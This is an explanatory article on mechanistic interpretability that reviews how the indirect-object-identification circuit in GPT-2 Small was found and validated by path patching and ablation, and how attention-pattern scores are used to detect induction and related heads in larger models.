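# Hand-validated circuits and automatically detected attention heads: what each supports about cause in language models of different sizes

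## Attention heads, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's output by the computations inside it. In language models, much of this work studies attention heads, which are small units that run side by side in each layer and move information from earlier words of a text to later ones. Researchers ask which heads carry out which tasks, and whether the answers still hold in larger models, which are much harder to study closely.

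Comparing a mechanism across model sizes is difficult because few models have trusted labels for their attention heads. GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models, does have them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced by hand 26 heads that together complete one kind of sentence, and tested by intervention what those heads do. For most other models, researchers have only a detection score, a number that a program computes for each head from, for example, where the head attends. If the mechanism then looks weaker in a larger model, that model may depend on it less, or the score may be high for the wrong heads.

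In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proposed a method for finding heads that take over when others fail. On GPT-2 Small, they could check it against eight heads that earlier researchers had documented. They had no such list for eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, so they tested the method there on induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) avoided mixing hand-validated and automatic labels by using the same automatic scores in all 12 of their models, which ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found that the relative importance of two types of head shifts with model size, but their comparison depends on a high score meaning the same thing in each model.

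### From tokens to logits

A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their results to the vector and leave the earlier content in place. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write this, with some details such as normalisation left out, as

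hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + fᵢˡ

where h is the vector for token i after layer l, a is what the attention part adds and f is what the MLP adds.

This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. That output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

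An attention head does its work in three steps. It compares a "query" vector computed from the current token with a "key" vector computed from each token up to and including that one, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. It then computes a "value" vector from each of those tokens and takes their weighted average. Finally it multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. For token i the head therefore writes

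outputᵢ = O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · V · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at token j, A is the attention pattern, and V and O are the value and output matrices.

The pattern A determines where a head's information comes from, and V and O determine what the head does with it. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two are separable, so a head can put nearly all its weight on the word "Mary" and then raise the logit of "Mary", lower it, or leave it unchanged. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10 (layer 10, head 7 and layer 11, head 10, both counted from zero), that attend to names and lower the logits of those names.

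The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up, so a researcher can change one and let the others run as before. The number of candidates rises quickly, though. These are the four GPT-2 models, with the head counts that Yin and Steinhardt give:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 12 | 12 | 144 |
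| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 | 20 | 720 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 48 | 25 | 1,200 |

Testing heads one at a time takes about eight times as many tests in GPT-2 XL as in GPT-2 Small. Testing them in pairs takes about seventy times as many (719,400 against 10,296).

A fixed number of heads also makes up a smaller share of the heads in a larger model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports an experiment that disabled the five heads in each model whose attention best fitted the induction pattern, then measured how much of the model's gain from repeated text disappeared. The loss ranged from 3.6% in GPT-2 Large to 63.7% across the models tested, and GPT-2 Medium had the second-lowest loss at 4.7%. The paper attributes the low figures to compensation by other heads. However, five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 Small and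 only 0.7% of those in GPT-2 Large, so the figures alone cannot show that induction matters less in larger models.

### The IOI task and the logit difference

Wang and colleagues studied sentences that call for indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, who receives the drink. "John" is the subject and appears twice. A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

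To measure how well a model does this, researchers subtract the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive value means the model gives "Mary" the higher probability. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 Small across 100,000 such prompts, and the right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names.

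Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons for trusting the logit difference more than the probability of the right name. First, it ignores anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that promotes names in general. Second, components' contributions to the logits add together, so a component that always takes one off the logit of a repeated name adds one to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. This additivity is approximate, because a normalisation step rescales the residual stream before the model computes the logits. A component's effect on probability depends on the starting point, and they estimate that adding two to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty. However, the logit difference rises both when the right name gains and when the wrong name loses, so crude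 damage to a model that favours the wrong name can look like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is said to carry out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues define it as part of a graph of the whole model, in which the nodes are components such as attention heads and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. Researchers can therefore run a circuit by switching off every node outside it, feeding in the prompt, and examining the resulting logits.

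How far findings about a circuit in one model apply to other models depends on what Rai and colleagues call universality, the extent to which similar circuits form in different models. If circuits are universal, findings from a small model also apply to large models that nobody has examined; otherwise, researchers must study each model separately for each task.

### Ablation and activation patching

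"Switching off" a head can mean several things, because later layers need some input from it. Ablation means replacing a component's output to see what is lost, and researchers use three kinds of replacement.

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. This is easy to do, but zero has no special meaning inside the network. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and suggested that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant background.

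Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies across those prompts and keeps what they share, so the choice of prompts matters. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would preserve the fact that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names and no repeats, like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

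The third replacement is the head's output on one other specific prompt. This is a case of activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on a target prompt while inserting an activation (a component's output) recorded on a source prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes three runs: an unaltered run on each prompt, and a third on the target prompt with the chosen activation replaced. If the output moves towards the answer for the source prompt, the activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers usually repeat this across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

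An invented example shows how far the replacements can differ. Suppose a model given the Mary-and-John prompt assigns "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 12, a difference of 3.0. Suppose also that one head contributes 1.5 of that difference, and that changing the head does not affect any later component. The effect of an ablation is the original logit difference minus the new one, as in *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests how well researchers can predict the results of such interventions.

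| Replacement for the head's output | What it contributes | New logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original run) | +1.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average over three-name prompts | +0.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Value from one three-name prompt | −0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Value from "... Mary gave a drink to" | −1.5 | 0 | 3.0 |

The head is the same in every row. In the last row, the correct answer to the source prompt is "John", so the inserted activation pushes the model toward the wrong name, and the measured effect is twice that of zero ablation. An effect size therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researcher substituted for the head's output.

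The choice of prompts also determines which components patching can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates components that process the language, and may miss those that recall the city. Patching does not detect components that behave the same way on both prompts, even if the model relies on them.

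### What "causal" means here

When researchers call a head causal for a task, they mean that the output would differ if the head's activation were different and the prompt stayed the same. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the quantity that patching usually estimates as the average of

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

where Y(a) is the output, for instance the logit difference, on the original prompt a. The other term is the output on the same prompt when the component M takes the value it would have had on a different prompt a′. The statement is about a particular change in a particular setting. It covers the prompts that the researcher used, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against extending it to others.

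What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Inserting a value from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether the original value was necessary for the behaviour. Inserting the original value into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, changing one leaves the behaviour intact, although restoring one is enough to bring it back. If the behaviour needs both heads, changing either disrupts it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A head with no measured effect may therefore still be part of the mechanism.

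Looking at where a head attends involves no such change, so it gives a different kind of evidence. Early work on transformers often treated attention patterns as explanations because maps of which word attends to which are easy to read. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the experiments that undermined this practice. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Michel and colleagues (2019) found that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the ones whose removal did the most harm. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention patterns are still a good source of hypotheses, but that researchers have to test them by intervening.

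The positions that receive the most attention can be very different from those where patching has the largest effect. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer whose input is a numbered list of values from number theory. Patching had the largest effect at position 31, which received almost no attention. Position 11 was one of the two most attended positions but was not among the ten with the largest effects.

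In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) studied the IOI task in Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and searched for heads that, at the end of the prompt, attend much more to the right name than to the wrong one. The attention patterns suggest that these heads deliver the answer, but accuracy did not fall when the top five were ablated by replacing their output with its average. It rose by 7 percentage points from a baseline of 90.4%, which may be little more than noise, since ablating random sets of five heads from the same layers raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The five heads do still affect performance on the task. Ablating another group, which attends to the repeated name, lowered accuracy by 33 points, while ablating both groups together lowered it by 53 and left the model favouring the wrong name on average.

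## How the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small was found and checked by hand

In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues first intervened on every head to find those that changed the answer, then examined where those heads attend and what they write. They started at the logits and worked backwards, looking at each step for the earlier heads that feed the heads they had already found. Xu used the opposite order in Pythia 1B, picking heads by their attention patterns and then finding that ablating them did not lower accuracy.

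### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching cannot reliably distinguish a head that affects the logits directly from one that affects them only through later heads, because changing a head's output also changes the input of every later head that reads it. Wang and colleagues therefore devised path patching, which measures the effect of one head (the sender) on a chosen receiver and blocks the routes that run through other heads. The receiver can be the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits, or the queries, keys or values of particular later heads.

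The method needs two versions of a prompt, the IOI prompt and one in which three unrelated names replace the original two, and it takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the three-name prompt and record every head's output.
2. Run it on the IOI prompt and record every head's output.
3. Run the IOI prompt again, with the sender's output taken from run 1 and every other head held at its output from run 2. The MLPs recompute as usual. Record what reaches the receiver.
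4. Run the IOI prompt a last time, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

The path's effect is the change in logit difference between run 2 and run 4, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A "direct" path in this sense may still pass through MLPs, since run 3 recomputes their outputs.

The team used the same kind of three-name prompts for mean ablation. These prompts keep the grammar of the original sentence but repeat no name. An early version of the work instead averaged over IOI prompts, which preserve the repetition, so ablating the heads that detect the repeated name seemed to do little. The team also averaged only within each of its 15 sentence templates. A given position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, so averaging across templates would have mixed their grammatical information.

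### From the logits back to the repeated name

In the first step the receiver was the final residual stream at the last token of the prompt, and each head in turn was the sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had large effects. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it.

The first three heads attend strongly to the right name, with an average weight of 0.59. The team ran two further tests of how these heads use the name they attend to. In the first, across 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed towards that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). In the second, the team took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended to that name alone. They then converted the result to logits. A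 head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three heads scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head, and the team called them name movers. L10H7 and L11H10 attend in the same way but push the name's logit down. When the team reversed the sign of their matrices, these two scored 98%, against 12% for an average head, and the team called them negative name movers.

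In the second step, the team asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Attention depends on queries and keys, and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably holds little information about the task. The team therefore patched the paths into the name movers' queries at the last token. Four heads had a marked effect through these paths: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. Patching all four paths at once moved the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John". Because these heads normally keep attention off the subject, the team called them S-inhibition heads.

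S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" (0.51 on average), so the information they pass on must already be present there. It could be the identity of the repeated name (a token signal) or the place where that name first occurred (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of all four heads from prompts in which one or both signals differed, and measured the logit difference:

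| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these six values with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or exchanged name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the weight of the token signal. What it consists of was less clear. Wang and colleagues suspected the distance between the two occurrences of "John", since adding words at the start of the sentence left the logit difference unchanged (3.56 before, 3.57 after). Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, came to a different answer with a tool that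 splits activations into simpler features. They found that the signal depends on whether the repeated name comes after the word "and", and not on absolute or relative position.

In the third step, the receiver was the S-inhibition heads' values, and the senders were heads at the second "John". Of the four heads that stood out, L0H1 and L3H0 attend from the second "John" to the first, and the team called them duplicate-token heads. The other two, L5H5 and L6H9, attend to the word just after the first "John", as induction heads do. The team added three more heads, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9, to these two classes because they affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, although their attention patterns are less distinct.

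An induction head can find the word after an earlier "John" only if a head in an earlier layer has written "John" into that word's residual stream. The team looked for such heads by patching paths into the induction heads' keys at that word, and found the previous-token heads, L2H2 and L4H11.

All the evidence so far came from IOI sentences, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the early heads behave the same way elsewhere. They gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. L2H2 and L4H11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. L5H5 and L6H9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy, and among the top 20 for raising the logit of the token that came next. L0H10, however, did not stand out on this test.

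A last patching experiment connected the duplicate-token and induction heads to the position signal. Replacing their outputs with outputs from prompts with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Using outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

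### How the backup heads came to light

Every class so far had more than one member, so the search might have missed some name movers. To check, the team ablated all three known name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only about 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the first path-patching step in the ablated model. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main source of the right answer, and L10H7, which normally works against it, now contributed slightly in its favour. A search that patches one head at a time in the intact model gives such heads low scores, because the name movers are still producing the answer.

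The team selected eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2% after the ablation, and called them backup name movers. They describe this cut-off as arbitrary. Before the ablation, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. The team guessed that the backup behavior came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

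These are the seven classes, with the place in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" where each is active:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Word after the first "John" | Write "John" into the next word's residual stream |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Second "John" | Find the first "John" |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Second "John" | Find the word after the first "John" |
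| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Last token | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Last token | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Last token | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Last token | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

The 26 heads are 18% of the heads in the model. Each is counted at only one position, so they make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. A conference abstract by Wang and colleagues gives 28 heads in seven classes, so the circuit's membership was not fixed from the start.

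### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for judging whether the list of heads as a whole is right, which tests of individual heads cannot show. F(C) is the average logit difference when the model runs with every head outside the circuit C ablated, and F(M) is the average logit difference for the whole model M, which is 3.56.

Faithfulness compares the two directly:

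|F(M) − F(C)|

The result was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit alone achieves 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit can be faithful and still omit half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate groups of heads, either of which can solve the task. A researcher who finds only one group has a perfectly faithful circuit. The omission shows up when the researcher removes that group from both sides: nothing remains of the circuit, while the model carries on with the other group. Completeness generalises this check. For every subset K of the circuit's heads, the incompleteness score

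|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model without the heads in K.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. They tried random subsets, and then whole classes such as all the name movers. Both gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then built subsets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, and reached 3.09. That is 87% of the model's normal logit difference, so the circuit and the model behave very differently after the same removals. The greedily built sets mixed heads from several classes (one was L2H2, L5H5, L5H8, L9H6 and L9H9), and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

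The team ran the same tests on a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads and only two heads each in the induction and duplicate-token classes. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so judging by faithfulness alone would have meant preferring a circuit that leaves out half the heads. The tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the two circuits did about equally badly on the greedy test.

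The third criterion, minimality, guards against heads that do nothing. For each head v in the circuit there should be some set K of other heads for which the score

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is high. In words, once the heads in K are gone, removing v as well should make a clear difference. Removing the other three S-inhibition heads left a logit difference of 1.01, for example, and removing L8H10 too brought it down to 0.24, a change of 22% of the original 3.56. Every head reached at least 1%, though L9H0 only just did so (from 0.45 to 0.41).

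Minimality is an easy test to pass because the researchers may choose the most favourable K for each head, and a change in either direction counts. With L9H9 and L10H0 already gone, removing the name mover L9H6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. L9H6 therefore passed, although its label implies that removing it would lower the difference.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested the IOI circuit against three stricter statistical conditions for an ideal circuit, and it failed all three. The first is that, on a random prompt, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as the model is to outperform the circuit. The second is that, once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance. The third is that each edge in the circuit should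 matter more than edges added at random. About 20% of the circuit's edges could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. However, the circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

### What the first study left unvalidated

The circuit consists only of attention heads. The MLPs run unaltered throughout, and the 87% faithfulness figure depends on them. Wang and colleagues found that ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The task therefore requires MLP computation that the circuit does not describe.

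The team also gathered less evidence for the roles of the early heads than for those of the name movers. For the duplicate-token heads, they did not check whether the query and key matrices are built to detect identical tokens, or whether the output matrices copy position. For the induction heads, they did not repeat the weight analysis that earlier researchers had done in smaller models. Induction heads were known for predicting the next token in a repeated sequence, but in this circuit their output points to a position, and the team did not investigate how. They also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

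### Prompts that repeat both names

If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when a prompt repeats both names. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names appear twice. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of these prompts, against 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition. However, the model still ranked the right name higher in more than three quarters of the prompts that repeat both names, even though discarding repeated names cannot identify the answer there.

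In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind. They used 200 prompts that mentioned the recipient twice and 200 that mentioned the recipient three times. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so the ideal value is 1.

| Prompts | Model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
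|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Recipient mentioned twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Recipient mentioned three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's performance falls as the repetitions increase, while the circuit's barely drops. Nainani and colleagues traced this difference to the practice of ablating everything outside the circuit. The circuit has an input to the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but none from the second "Mary", since ordinary IOI prompts have no second "Mary". The ablation therefore removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated and leaves only the evidence that points to the right answer. L8H6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mostly to "John" in the isolated circuit. The circuit scores well on these prompts because of the ablation, so its score does not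 reflect how the full model solves them.

The list of heads held up better than the account of what they compute. Adding ten edges from the second "Mary", with no new heads, brought the circuit's logit difference to 1.621, much closer to the model's 2.118. For three mentions, 20 extra edges gave 0.974, against the model's 1.227. Starting from the existing circuit makes this result more likely, but Nainani and colleagues also repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads. One head, L2H2, turned out to have an unexpected role in the choice between two repeated names. It was labelled a previous-token head, but it attends mostly to whichever name comes first in the prompt, and both the model and the extended circuit do better when that name is the right answer.

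### What the negative heads do outside the task

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer to hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation of this behavior by studying L10H7 on ordinary web text.

They found that L10H7 suppresses copying. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. In an IOI sentence, earlier heads copy "Mary", so L10H7 lowers the logit of the right answer.

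The evidence comes from the weights as well as from behaviour. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, a prediction of the token draws the head's attention most strongly to that same token. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head's output except this mechanism. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, and compared that with the movement caused by ablating the head's direct effect altogether:

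share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression kept) / (change with the head ablated)

The result was 76.9%. The account does not predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act, nor does it explain why such heads form. L10H7 reduces the model's overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it, which fits the idea of hedging.

Copy suppression also explains part of the backup effect. If an ablation removes the name movers, earlier heads predict "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress and the logit of "Mary" recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation on the IOI task to these two heads. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, report that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit already oppose the name movers in the intact model, so much of the apparent compensation is a reduction in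 that existing opposition.

"Negative name mover" therefore describes L10H7 correctly on IOI prompts but poorly in general. Most other heads probably have no single role. After inspecting the features associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated functions.

### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 Small gets fewer than 1% of IOI prompts wrong, so an average over all prompts contains almost no information about its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. They generated 100,000 prompts, and the model got 884 of them wrong. They then scored the circuit on those 884 and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right.

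With the other heads' outputs replaced by their averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit gave the correct name. It still scored very well on the usual measure, with a faithfulness of 0.956. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had given by equally narrow margins, with agreement of 14.8% on the errors and 94.9% on the correct answers. Changing the ablation method to use outputs from individual three-name prompts raised agreement on errors to 40.6% and lowered agreement on correct answers to 91.2%.

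An automatic search for missing components then added 63 pairs of a head and a position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, these additions raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with a matching structure reproduced at best 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

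The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original, and Zhang and colleagues traced how they arise. In one example, the prompt ends with "Courtney gave a bone to", and the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Replacing the information from the object, here "bone", with that from "snack" restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 cases. The object affects how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name, and these heads then direct the name movers to the wrong name. When the team patched only the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads into the original circuit, the circuit made the model's mistake in 120 cases. The heads that Wang and colleagues identified therefore also contribute to the errors, but some of the inputs that cause these errors come from outside the circuit.

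A smaller group of errors is in the first layer, where the additions include L0H1 and L0H10 at the position of the correct name. The circuit already included both heads, but only at the repeated name. A hand label therefore applies to a head at one position in the sentence, and the same head can contribute to the task in another way at other positions.

### What hand validation guarantees

The evidence for hand labels is stronger for some heads than for others. Path patching shows that L9H9 has a large direct effect on the answer, and its attention and weights both show that it copies names. An automatic method that fails to find L9H9 in GPT-2 Small has therefore missed a real part of the circuit. Missing L9H0 is not clearly an error, because that head was included through an arbitrary threshold and changes the logit difference by about 1% in the most favourable test. A study that counts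 both heads equally when it scores a detection method ignores this difference in evidence.

The labels are even weaker evidence about heads that are not on the list. Wang and colleagues showed that the 26 listed heads are nearly enough to produce the right answer on their prompts, but not that the other 118 play no part. Both the greedy completeness test and the 63 additions indicate that some of them do. If a detection method selects an unlisted head, the method may be wrong or the hand search may have missed a contributor, and only an intervention on that head can settle which.

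None of this work establishes which heads do the same job in another model. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 Medium and again found a few heads that directly affect the logits. However, not all of these heads attend to the two names, and the team took this as a sign that they behave in more complex ways than the name movers in GPT-2 Small.

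## Detecting heads by their attention patterns

Wang and colleagues needed many separate experiments to label 26 heads in one model. To find the corresponding heads in another model, researchers usually start by scoring every head on how closely its attention fits a template. This takes only a few runs of the model and no interventions, so researchers can compute the scores for any model whose attention patterns they can read.

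### The repeated-sequence test

The standard test feeds the model T random tokens, followed by the same T tokens in the same order. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so a head cannot use either to decide where to attend. Let A(p, q) be the weight that a head at position p gives to position q. The three usual scores are averages of this weight:

previous-token score = average of A(p, p−1) for p from 2 to 2T

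duplicate-token score = average of A(p, p−T) for p from T+1 to 2T

induction score = average of A(p, p−T+1) for p from T+1 to 2T−1

For a token at position p in the second copy, the earlier occurrence is at position p−T, and the token that followed it is at p−T+1. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) states the induction score in this form, with T = 1,000.

An invented head shows the calculation for T = 3. The sequence is "cat blue run cat blue run", and each row gives the head's attention from one position:

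| From | 1 cat | 2 blue | 3 run | 4 cat | 5 blue | 6 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blue | 0.8 | 0.2 | | | | |
| 3 run | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | | | |
| 4 cat | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | | |
| 5 blue | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| 6 run | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

The induction score averages the head's attention at positions 4 and 5. The head puts 0.7 of its attention on "blue" from the second "cat" and 0.6 on "run" from the second "blue", so the score is 0.65. The duplicate-token score is 0.13, the average of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The previous-token score is 0.24, the average of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Most of that comes from position 2, where the head has only one earlier token to attend to. This distortion is negligible in longer sequences.

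The length of the sequence also affects what a score means. In the second copy, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token between 0.01 and 0.02 when T is 50, but at most 0.001 when T is 1,000. A score of 0.1 is therefore much further above chance in the longer test.

When a sequence is repeated exactly, each token's earlier copy is T tokens back, so a head that always attends that distance back gets a high duplicate-token score without comparing any tokens. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which splits a model's weights into simpler parts, avoids this in its duplicate-token test by shuffling the second half. Each token there still has an earlier copy, but at an unpredictable distance.

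Some researchers use ordinary text instead. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) scored 192 heads on 50 passages from simple stories and found five induction heads, all in the same layer. Earlier work had found induction heads spread over several layers, so the paper suggests that the model's compressed form of attention forces them into one. However, a head may attend to the right word in a story because of the word's grammar or topic, so the choice of test could also have affected which heads qualified.

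Tests on random tokens, by contrast, can miss conditions that matter in real sentences. L4H11 is one of the two previous-token heads in the IOI circuit. *Weights Read and Write Features* examined its attention from "went" to "John" and found that some of the parts producing this attention respond specifically to names. Ablating these parts together with more general ones suppressed the previous-token pattern.

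An induction head, as originally defined, finds the token after an earlier match and copies it to the output. The induction score also has the limitation that it measures only the first of these. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for using the attention half alone. It cites Bansal and colleagues (2023), who removed heads in order of their copying scores and saw the model's total copying capacity fall almost linearly from the start. If nearly all heads copy to some extent, copying does little to distinguish induction heads. But without a measure of copying, a high induction score gives no information about what the head writes.

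### Turning scores into a list

Every head gets a score, so a list of induction heads needs a cut-off. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) recomputed the three scores with T = 100. The top three duplicate-token heads scored far above the rest, but the previous-token and induction scores declined gradually from head to head. When this happens, the boundary between induction heads and other heads is partly a convention.

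The simplest convention is to select a fixed number or share of the highest-scoring heads. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2%, which is about three heads in GPT-2 Small and 24 in GPT-2 XL. This rule selects heads even if none fits the template well, and the number selected cannot show whether larger models have more heads that do.

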